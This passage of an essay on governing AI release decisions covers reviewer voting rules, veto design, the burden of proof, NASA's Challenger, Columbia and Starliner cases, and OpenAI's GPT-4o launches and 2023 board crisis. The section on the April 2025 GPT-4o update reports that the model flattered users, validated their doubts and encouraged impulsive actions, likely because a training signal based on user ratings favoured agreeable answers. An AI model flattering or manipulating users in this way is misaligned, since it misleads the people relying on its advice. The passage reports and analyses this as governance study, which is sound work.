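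Strategic voting is a problem mainly for companies that would do better with a majority rule anyway, or whose reviewers worry less about accidents than the people who wrote the rule. The head of risk should still refuse if a wrong release is more than 11.6 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which is the same ratio above which unanimity works better than a majority. Even in those companies, the damage may be moderate. If the reviewers consider a wrong release eight times as bad as a wrong refusal, then in the voting model each reviewer would approve about 9% of the candidates that failed that reviewer's own tests, and the group would approve 4.8% of unsafe models.

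Experiments support the theory's predictions about individuals more than its prediction about groups. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put people in groups of three or six and gave each person a private clue about which of two answers was right. Some groups decided by majority and others by unanimity, with or without deliberation first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of a conviction even though their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction.

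Participants in voting experiments usually know how reliable their clues are, but a reviewer of a new AI model does not know her own error rate. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, did not tell participants how reliable their clues were and still found strategic voting, so reviewers would probably vote strategically despite this uncertainty.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replied that simple jury models leave out communication and mistrials, and that jurors may have good reason to vote honestly when both are included. Release reviewers can likewise compare test results before voting, and a developer can resubmit a refused model with a better filter, much as a court can retry a defendant after a hung jury. But *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some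 people have thought". A member who can block a launch alone has less need to persuade the others, and a member who wants the launch has a reason to keep quiet about small doubts.

Sharing a decision can also make each person less careful. Sah and Stiglitz observe that more important decisions usually need more people's approval, so each person matters less. They offer this as a possible reason why people in important positions feel powerless. A reviewer who feels powerless, or who expects two colleagues to catch any mistake, may also read the report less thoroughly. By a rough calculation from the example, two-of-three voting no longer catches more unsafe models than one careful reviewer if carelessness raises each reviewer's rate of wrong approvals from 30% to just over 36%. With unanimity, the rate would have to reach 67%. Carelessness from sharing the decision is therefore a serious objection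 to majority voting but a weaker one to unanimity, as long as the reviewers don't all become careless about the same problem.

Delay is the objection executives are most likely to raise. Much of the delay depends on whether people review the model one after another or at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz point out that sequential decisions take longer, and that a project may lose value in the meantime because of what competitors do. If each review takes a week, a hierarchy of three needs three weeks to approve a model, while a committee of three working at the same time needs one. The hierarchy saves some work because later reviewers never see a model that an earlier one has refused, but with the numbers above it still averages 2.6 reviews per model, compared with the committee's three. The committee is clearly the better choice for a company in a hurry.

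In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) found that groups tend to choose less restrictive voting rules when reaching a decision is costly and a bad decision imposes few costs on those who disagree with it. Groups also earned higher profits under less restrictive rules. These findings are a reason not to delay trivial decisions by requiring more signatures. They apply much less to a frontier release, where an accident would mostly harm people outside the group.

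### One person acting alone

When any one of several people can start something, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse and show that it leads to too many harmful initiatives even if everyone involved is altruistic and unbiased. If each of *N* people independently has probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful initiative to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Each additional person therefore makes a mistake more likely, whereas in the jury theorem a larger group is usually safer.

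A company creates the same problem if it lets several executives approve releases separately, because a product team refused by one can ask another. If three executives each have an independent 30% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, the chance that at least one would approve it is 65.7%. The company can prevent this by recording each refusal and requiring the team to return to the same person or go to someone more senior. The problem is harder to solve between companies, because one company cannot prevent it by improving its own voting rule. If five developers each considered publishing the weights of an equally dangerous model, with the same 30% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one would publish is 83%.

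Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem arises in reverse when any one person can block a decision, because the most pessimistic person then decides for the group. They cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, some of which may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. In the worked example, three people who must all agree refuse 27% of safe models, and seven would refuse 52%. A company that requires approval from every department with an interest in safety could end up refusing most of its safe models, which would give its executives a good excuse to ignore the rule.

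Their answer is a principle of conformity, under which people who could start or block something alone should do so less often. Someone about to block a launch should treat everyone else's approval as evidence, and perhaps defer to them. Feddersen and Pesendorfer see much the same reasoning as the weakness of unanimity. Whether the head of risk should follow the principle depends on how her colleagues reached their views. If they tested the model independently, their approval reduces the probability that it is unsafe from 44% to 8%. If both copied the chief executive, their approvals count as only one opinion, and the probability is 21%. If they would have approved anything, the probability is still 44%, and she has no reason to defer.

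*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support it. In release decisions, a company that wrongly delays a safe model can still launch it a month later, but it cannot take back the weights of an unsafe model once it has published them. It therefore seems reasonable to discourage people from approving a release alone much more strongly than from blocking one alone.

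### Practical choices

A secret vote protects reviewers from a chief executive who can dismiss them, but it also lets a careless reviewer avoid responsibility. Secrecy protects very little in a small group. If three people approve unanimously, everyone knows how each of them voted, and after a two-to-one vote the dissenter is usually easy to guess. A better arrangement is to give the named votes and reasons to a board committee and tell the chief executive only the result and the technical objections. This protects reviewers only as long as the directors keep the names to themselves, so it works best when the committee also controls the dismissal of reviewers.

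Later speakers may follow earlier ones, so each reviewer should write down a provisional vote with reasons before the meeting. The group can then discuss the evidence, starting with the most junior member, and vote again. The chief executive can answer questions but should leave before the discussion. Some reviewers will change their minds for good reasons, such as a colleague finding an error in a test, so a changed vote isn't by itself evidence of pressure. But if internal auditors find that almost all the changed votes over twenty launches went from refusal to approval, the directors should ask why.

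Expertise makes independence harder to achieve. A company might appoint a biologist, a cybersecurity specialist and an expert on misalignment, and require all three to approve. If the model's biological capabilities make it dangerous, only the biologist is likely to notice, and the other two will probably approve. The group's chance of missing the danger is then close to 30%, rather than the 2.7% it would be if all three could detect it independently. Having two specialists in each field would reduce it to about 9%, but if all six had to approve and each refused 10% of safe models, the company would refuse 47% of them. A partial solution is for each specialist to explain the evidence well enough for the others to question it, and for at least one member to have no specialty and the time to read everything.

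The rules also need to cover absences. If a launch needs only the agreement of the reviewers present, and one of three is on vacation, the chance of approving an unsafe model rises from 2.7% to 9%. An executive who wants approval could schedule the meeting during the vacation. Requiring everyone to attend, however, lets any member block a launch by staying away, as Bostrom and colleagues note about committees in general. The company can avoid both problems by naming a substitute for each member in advance, provided that the chief executive does not choose the substitutes.

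Terms of office matter partly because of who makes the appointments. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are more centralized. A capable person at the top chooses good successors, but a poor one can do more damage. OpenAI's leadership appoints every member of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so the group's quality depends heavily on who leads the company. The same problem arises with directors chosen under a sitting chief executive.

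Longer, staggered terms would help. If three reviewers served three-year terms and one term ended each year, a new chief executive who controlled all the appointments could not install a majority until the second annual vacancy. Under a unanimity rule, the last original reviewer could still block a launch until the third vacancy. However, longer terms may leave the company stuck with a poor reviewer, and expertise can go out of date within three years in a field that changes this quickly. Barring reappointment would also remove reviewers' incentive to please whoever decides on renewals, though they may still hope for another job at the company afterwards.

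## Designing a veto, the burden of proof and the override

When a release needs every reviewer's agreement, each reviewer holds a veto. The strength of that veto depends on details that the voting rule does not specify, such as how long a refusal lasts, whether the reviewer must prove that the model is dangerous, and who can override the refusal. NASA's accident investigations are the best available record of how these details work under pressure.

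### The parts of a veto

The veto holder should be a named person, with a named deputy for absences. The company must also decide who can withdraw a refusal. If the head of risk at the invented company refuses a release on Friday and her superior can withdraw that refusal on Monday, her refusal is only advice to him, because he holds the veto.

Narrow grounds for refusing, such as a failed test, stop the veto holder from blocking a launch because she dislikes the product, but they don't cover dangers that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee. Broad grounds cover new dangers but invite arguments about whether an objection is really about safety. A reasonable compromise is to let her refuse whenever she cannot confirm that the residual risk is within the company's stated limit. She would have to write down the harm she fears, her evidence and what would change her mind, but she would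 not have to put a number on the risk.

If nobody decides, the model should stay unreleased. The head of risk still needs a deadline, so that she cannot block a release indefinitely by putting off her decision. The deadline should run from the day she receives the final model and the complete test results. If it were a fixed calendar date, the product team could use up her time by delivering late.

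A refusal can last for a fixed number of days, until the veto holder withdraws it, or until the company meets conditions that the veto holder has set. Conditions help most when they are specific. Engineers can work towards a filter that misses fewer than one rephrased question in 500, but if the condition is only to make the model "safer", they can't tell when they have met it. The veto should not apply to withdrawing a model or tightening its safeguards, because a company may need to do either in the middle of the night.

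The written refusal should reach the chief executive and the directors on the same day and before the launch. It should stay on file even if the head of risk later changes her mind.

### Absolute vetoes, delays and second signatures

An absolute veto holds until its holder withdraws it. A suspensive veto only delays a decision, as when the British House of Lords holds up a bill that the House of Commons can eventually pass without the Lords' consent. A third arrangement lets the chief executive override a refusal only if a second person also signs. The table applies each arrangement to the launch planned for Tuesday, given that the filter takes three weeks to repair.

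| Arrangement | What happens to the launch | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto | It waits until the head of risk agrees | Nobody else can supply her consent | One mistaken person can block a safe model indefinitely |
| Suspensive veto of 14 days | It waits two weeks, and then the chief executive can go ahead | She can use it on an uncertain warning without doing much damage | The chief executive can wait two weeks and launch with the faulty filter |
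| Override with a second signature | It goes ahead once both people accept the residual risk in writing | The company can correct a mistaken refusal quickly | It restrains little if the chief executive chooses the second signatory |

An absolute veto can be weaker than it looks, because its holder may hesitate to use such a drastic power, and a chief executive who has no other way around a refusal has more reason to replace the holder. A suspensive veto, which only delays a release, is easier to use. The length of the delay should depend on how long it takes to test the disputed point, which may be much less than the time needed to fix the problem. If the chief executive can override a veto with a second signature, the second signatory should come from outside management and read the refusal itself, not the chief executive's summary of it.

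It seems best to combine the last two. A refusal would stop the launch long enough to test the disputed point. The chief executive could then override it with the signature of a director chosen in advance. The main exception is publishing a model's weights, where an absolute veto is easier to defend because nobody can undo the release.

### Proving safety or proving danger

Any of these vetoes can fail if its holder has to prove too much. Suppose *p* is the probability that a model is unsafe, *L* is the loss from releasing an unsafe model, and *C* is the loss from delaying a safe one. The expected loss is *pL* from releasing the model and (1 − *p*)*C* from delaying it, so the company should delay whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

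If a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong delay, the company should delay once the chance of danger passes one in eleven, or about 9%. A rule requiring the head of risk to be 95% sure that the model is dangerous before she can refuse makes sense only if a wrong delay is 19 times as bad as a wrong release. When the probability of danger is between 9% and 95%, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, and most real disputes probably fall in that range.

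Executives can fairly object that nobody can prove a model completely safe, so the company has to say in advance how much evidence of safety is enough. It can require less evidence when a mistaken release is easy to reverse. If wrongly releasing a model and wrongly delaying it would be equally bad, the threshold is a 50% probability that the model is safe.

### The night before the Challenger launch

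On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, heard that Challenger might launch the next morning in temperatures of about 26°F. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between booster segments. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F, hot gas had blown past some of these seals, and the engineers feared that colder rubber would seal too slowly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) later took testimony from almost everyone involved.

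That evening Thiokol held a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, and its booster program manager, Joe Kilminster, said he could not recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at this advice but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, challenged the engineers' reasoning and reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy later said the remark was out of context. His point was that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

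Hardy's answer meant that Thiokol had a veto in practice, and nobody at NASA overrode it. Instead, Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues. The break lasted about half an hour, and around ten engineers took part. Two of them, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that they were not persuading anyone. According to Boisjoly, senior vice president Jerald Mason then said that they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and another vice president made the decision without polling the engineers.

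Kilminster went back on the line and recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. The next morning Challenger exploded 73 seconds after liftoff with seven people aboard, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts.

Lund's testimony is the clearest account of how the burden of proof moved. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. He did not notice the change until days later, but Boisjoly felt it at the time. When Marshall asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he lacked the data and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" compared with earlier flights.

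Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have met that standard, because five of the seals had not failed and a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. Evidence of a serious chance of failure would have been enough to stop the launch under the old burden of proof, but not under the new one.

The dispute also never reached the people in charge of the launch. Mulloy considered it a matter for his own level and thought Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it. Marshall's director heard at about 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two organizations now agreed. The launch director and the two senior shuttle officials above Marshall all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known, although hindsight may have influenced his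 answer.

Requiring a second signature to override a refusal would not have helped, because Thiokol had formally withdrawn its refusal. If a rule had allowed only Thiokol's engineers to withdraw an engineering objection, the refusal would still have stood at midnight. If NASA had required staff to report withdrawn objections too, the launch director would have learned that Thiokol had taken no more than half an hour to reverse its position.

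NASA's formal controls on the O-rings had a similar weakness. After a seal eroded badly in 1985, Mulloy's project placed a constraint on later launches, a restriction that someone had to resolve or waive before each flight. Mulloy himself waived it six times in a row before Challenger, and the officials above him did not know it existed.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". But Mason testified that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider.

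### Diane Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the important decisions came years before the launch and that managers had not knowingly gambled with safety. When the O-rings first showed damage, engineers and managers studied it, concluded that there was still a safety margin, and kept flying. Each later case of damage looked only slightly worse than what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people gradually come to treat a departure from the original standard as normal. In her account, the participants were mostly following the rules, and Boisjoly's argument looked weak by NASA's ordinary standards of evidence.

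The commission's evidence supports much of this. Its chapter on the history of the booster traced the accident to a faulty joint that NASA and Thiokol finally treated as "an acceptable flight risk". By the time of Challenger, Marshall no longer logged O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports went up to the officials who might have questioned it. Boisjoly presented a chart that evening that included his reasons for having been comfortable flying in warmer weather.

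Vaughan's explanation is less convincing for the last half hour, when Lund changed his recommendation after his customer objected and his boss asked him to think like a manager. The executives discussed tests showing that a badly cut O-ring could still seal, which gave them some technical basis for changing their minds, but they had no new evidence about cold. The two explanations are compatible. Gradual acceptance may explain why the engineers had to argue about one cold night instead of the design of the joint, and pressure helps explain why they lost.

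But they call for different remedies. If the main problem is pressure, a company should protect the person who refuses. If it is gradual acceptance, that protection may not be enough, because the person who can refuse may have grown used to the risk along with everyone else. Suppose the invented company's standard is a filter that misses one question in 500. It accepts one in 400 for one launch, one in 250 for the next and one in 100 for the third. After three exceptions, the filter misses five times as many questions as the standard allows. To prevent this, exceptions should expire after one launch, and each request for a new one should state the original standard and how many exceptions came before.

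### An independent technical authority after Columbia

In January 2003, foam insulation hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing to assess the damage, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers again had to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe.

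In August 2003 the board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or program costs. If it had existed before the Challenger launch, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint, and Marshall could not have stopped calling erosion an anomaly.

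NASA first gave this authority to individual engineers who held warrants from its chief engineer. In 2006 it moved much of the work to its field centers, and the authority now runs through the center directors. The change brought the authority closer to the people who know the hardware, but made it less independent than the board had proposed, since a center director has reasons to want the center's programs to succeed.

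NASA's program management rules provide for technical authorities in engineering, safety, and health whose funding does not depend on the program. Accepting a risk to human safety takes three decisions. The technical authorities must agree that the technical case is sound and the risk acceptable. The people who will bear the risk, or someone who speaks for them, must consent. The program manager must then formally accept it. An AI developer could copy the first and third steps, but the second has no obvious equivalent when the people at risk are the general public.

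NASA also has a formal dissent procedure. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a review by higher management. If they ask for a review, both sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send it to the next level up. The dispute can go as far as the NASA administrator. The joint document is valuable because it keeps either side from summarizing the other's argument for the managers reviewing the dispute.

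The weak point in NASA's dissent rules is that a program manager can proceed at risk while a dispute is pending, as long as the next level of management knows. Resolving the dispute first is preferred but not required. That is sensible for building a part that NASA can later replace. But a launch or the publication of a model's weights can't be undone, so a dissent offers little protection if the decision can go ahead before the dispute is resolved.

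### What happened with Starliner

Boeing's Starliner spacecraft put this system under pressure in June 2024. Several thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts aboard, and it temporarily lost the ability to move forward. The crew and controllers recovered enough thrusters to dock. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the astronauts should come home in it. NASA returned the capsule empty in September, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

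NASA published the results of an independent investigation on February 19, 2026, and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which covers costly damage as well as deaths. The investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organization had worked. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some of them thought NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to prove it safe. NASA staff or contractors had described the same reversal of the burden of proof twice before.

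*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026), a blog post by the management scholar Michael Roberto, reproduces part of the investigators' findings. Program and Boeing leaders had consistently signaled that they were ready to bring the crew home in Starliner. The technical authorities felt that these leaders undervalued or ignored their input, and it took "governance intervention" to ensure further data analysis before the final decision. One person recalled colleagues asking why they should bother to object when the man in charge had already chosen his direction.

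The technical authority did better than Thiokol's engineers had. The extra analysis took place, and NASA chose the more cautious option. Starliner landed safely without a crew, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip, but another thruster failed on the way down, leaving no backup, and one more failure would have killed anyone aboard. The result still depended on senior officials stepping in, and the technical authorities were ignored for weeks despite their formal powers.

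Those powers were even less effective before the flight. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed tests, and NASA accepted the risk of further failures without resolving the overheating problem behind them. The investigators traced this partly to a hands-off contract that left NASA knowing too little about the spacecraft. The agency's safety advisers later made a similar criticism, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. A right to refuse is of little use to someone if the contractor holds most of the evidence.

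The investigators also blamed NASA's wish to keep two companies capable of carrying astronauts, which made managers more willing to accept risk. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes administrator Jared Isaacman as saying that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds". People who are always preparing for a launch rarely have time to reopen an old problem, and in the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date.

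The lack of an official declaration that something had gone wrong made the dispute over the crew's return worse. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, outside experts who advise NASA and Congress, found that NASA should have declared a mishap or a "high visibility close call" soon after docking. That would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. Without it, nobody was sure who owned the risk or who would decide, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. NASA had planned to use the close-call label for the problems on Starliner's first uncrewed test, but it did not use it in 2024, when people were aboard. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that Isaacman attributed this to concern for the program's reputation. An independent body should therefore be able to make such a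 declaration itself.

A year earlier, the same panel had commended NASA's handling of the mission, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) also found open retaliation for raising safety concerns "exceedingly unlikely" at NASA, but warned that a dismissive or disrespectful response could still silence people. Witnesses later described responses of this kind, including yelling in meetings and colleagues berating safety engineers with their microphones muted. An outside panel that talks mostly to senior leaders may not hear about such behavior for some time.

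### The GPT-4o schedule

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Their sources said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. An unnamed member of the Preparedness team said that one week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

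A person with a veto can only act on what the tests have found by the launch date, so whoever sets that date also limits the grounds for refusing. The GPT-4o case is relevant for this reason, though there is no public evidence that a tester tried to stop the release or that a longer schedule would have revealed a dangerous capability.

The effect of shortening a testing schedule depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose testers can try 100 independent dangerous questions a week. If a filter blocks all 300 questions in three weeks, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of such questions. After one week without a failure, they can be equally confident only that it misses no more than about 3%. If the product team must show that the miss rate is below 1%, cutting the schedule to one week prevents the launch. If the head of risk must instead show that the rate is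 above 1%, the cut makes a launch easier because she has less time to find failures. Putting the burden on the product team therefore gives executives a reason to allow enough time for testing.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is better documented, because the company published an account of its mistake. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

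Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to launch based on these results despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

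Like Boisjoly, these testers had experience and a suspicion, while the other side had numbers. Those numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because a model that flatters people tends to do well on a test of whether people like it. The flattery probably improved the result that OpenAI used to dismiss the warning. If a suspected fault could have produced a good test result, that result should not count for much against the suspicion.

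OpenAI's rules did not help the testers either. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had some tests for problems such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop launches. The testers' warning was therefore not an accepted reason to refuse a launch. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided to launch, so it is unclear who weighed the evidence or whether anyone had to sign off.

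The company could at least reverse the decision. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some users may have acted on bad advice in the meantime.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. It would treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence for them was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its deployment process, planned an optional early trial for some launches, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

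These changes substantially alter the grounds for refusing a launch and the burden of proof. A tester can now object to a model's personality without first finding quantitative evidence that outweighs the A/B test. OpenAI did not explain who gives the approval, how long an objection lasts or who can override it. Under the Preparedness Framework, a "blocking" concern may still block a launch only if the chief executive or a delegate agrees.

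The newsletter Interconnects AI pointed out that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 but also about 19 of the 95 harmless ones. Only 4 of their 23 warnings, about 17%, would be right. If each warning stopped an update permanently, the company would lose 19 harmless updates to avoid 4 harmful ones.

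A short suspensive veto fits this situation much better. The testers could hold an update for a week while colleagues turned the testers' unease into a specific test. In April 2025, they might have given the old and new versions the same bad business plan and compared how much each praised it. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so delaying every one by a week would have added only five weeks in total.

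## Giving a board power over the chief executive

A week's hold on a suspicious update achieves little if the chief executive can lift it on the first day. Within a company, only the directors have authority over the chief executive. They can order the company to delay or withdraw a model, demand test results and interviews with staff, or dismiss the chief executive.

A board's powers to delay a launch and to demand reports both depend on its power to replace the chief executive. Directors can't delay a launch they haven't heard about, and most of what they hear comes from the chief executive. If he withholds a report or ignores an order, their last resort is to replace him, which may do more damage than they can accept.

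Suppose the directors of the invented company discover that the chief executive launched the model with the faulty filter after falsely telling them that the head of risk had agreed. They think keeping him will eventually do $10 billion of damage. If they dismiss him, most of the staff might quit, which would cost $40 billion. If the chance of that is 10%, dismissal has an expected cost of $4 billion, so they should dismiss him. But if the company's largest investor then offers a job to anyone who leaves, and this raises the chance to 50%, the expected cost becomes $20 billion and they should keep him. The investor can therefore change the outcome without a seat on the board, and a chief executive who foresees this has less reason to follow the board's orders.

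### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Their legal position was very strong because the nonprofit controlled the company and investors had no vote on its board.

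The directors gave little explanation at the time for removing Altman, so the best evidence of their reasons is sworn testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever had weighed his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In an October 2025 deposition, he described a 52-page memo about Altman that he had written for the outside directors, using a lot of material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

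Toner testified that the removal began with a conversation in which Sutskever raised serious concerns. In the live coverage by Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she attributed the decision to a pattern of behavior, including problems with honesty and candor, rather than any single act. She learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also increasingly doubted that the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the company, just as the stakes for AI safety were rising.

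Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice also reports that Altman disagreed with their assessments and told the jury he had not been trying to deceive the board. The four accounts are consistent but not fully independent, since Sutskever relied on Murati and the outside directors relied partly on Sutskever.

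The directors lost control of the company within days of the removal. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have prevented the sale.

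Some employees signed the letter for reasons other than trust in Altman. Rosie Campbell, the former employee who had worried about the GPT-4 test in India, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she considered even less likely to be devoted to AI safety. Her testimony appears in a press report that Sarkari Forms reposted. Murati, one of Altman's critics, also feared that the company would collapse, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Once enough people expected the company to collapse without Altman, even those who shared the directors' concerns had a reason to want him back.

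Altman returned five days after his removal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his conditions for returning. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that these included the departure of the original board and a new one vetted with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Questioned by OpenAI's own lawyer, Altman pointed out that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. But he had said on a podcast in 2024 that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and had called this a governance failure.

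### Whether better preparation would have helped

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm also criticized the old board for acting hastily, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond.

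This review is weakened by the fact that the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. Still, the summary is more than a defense of Altman, since it includes the finding that his relationship with the board had broken down. Its finding about safety is also compatible with the testimony. The directors did not remove him to stop a particular model, but directors cannot judge the safety of any model if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

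The criticism of the process is fair. With a full inquiry, the directors could have shown some evidence to employees, who were left with no reason to believe the board. They might also have negotiated with Microsoft and found a successor in advance. Instead, OpenAI had two interim chief executives in three days. But Toner has explained that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. A long investigation would have given him time to do that.

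A board could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that a serious complaint triggers an outside investigation, during which the chief executive goes on leave and a named deputy takes over. The board would then be following an agreed rule rather than acting without warning. Better preparation might have persuaded some employees like Campbell, but it would not have changed the value of their shares or Microsoft's interest in hiring them.

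Ordinary boards have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor used the low rate of dismissals at large US companies to estimate that the average board behaves as if replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this to the chief executive's hold over the board and a smaller part to real costs to shareholders. At OpenAI the real cost was probably much larger, because most of the company's value depended on several hundred people who could all move to the same partner.

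### Directors who join under a sitting chief executive

The episode also changed who would judge Altman in future. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) studied this kind of change at large US companies in *Co-opted Boards*. They define a co-opted director as one who joined the board after the chief executive took office. Their main measure is the share of directors who are co-opted. A second measure weights each director by years served, because newcomers may take time to gain influence.

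For example, if five of eight directors joined after the chief executive, the first measure is 62.5%. If those five have served two years each and the other three ten years, the second is 10 divided by 40, or 25%. The board may therefore be more independent than the first figure suggests, although that would change as the longer-serving directors retire.

As the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office rises, boards become less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor performance. They also pay the chief executive more, without tying pay more closely to results, and the company invests more. The standard measure of board independence, which counts all directors without ties to management, predicts these outcomes less well than one that counts only those who joined before the chief executive took office. Independent directors who joined later behaved much like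 directors who were not independent.

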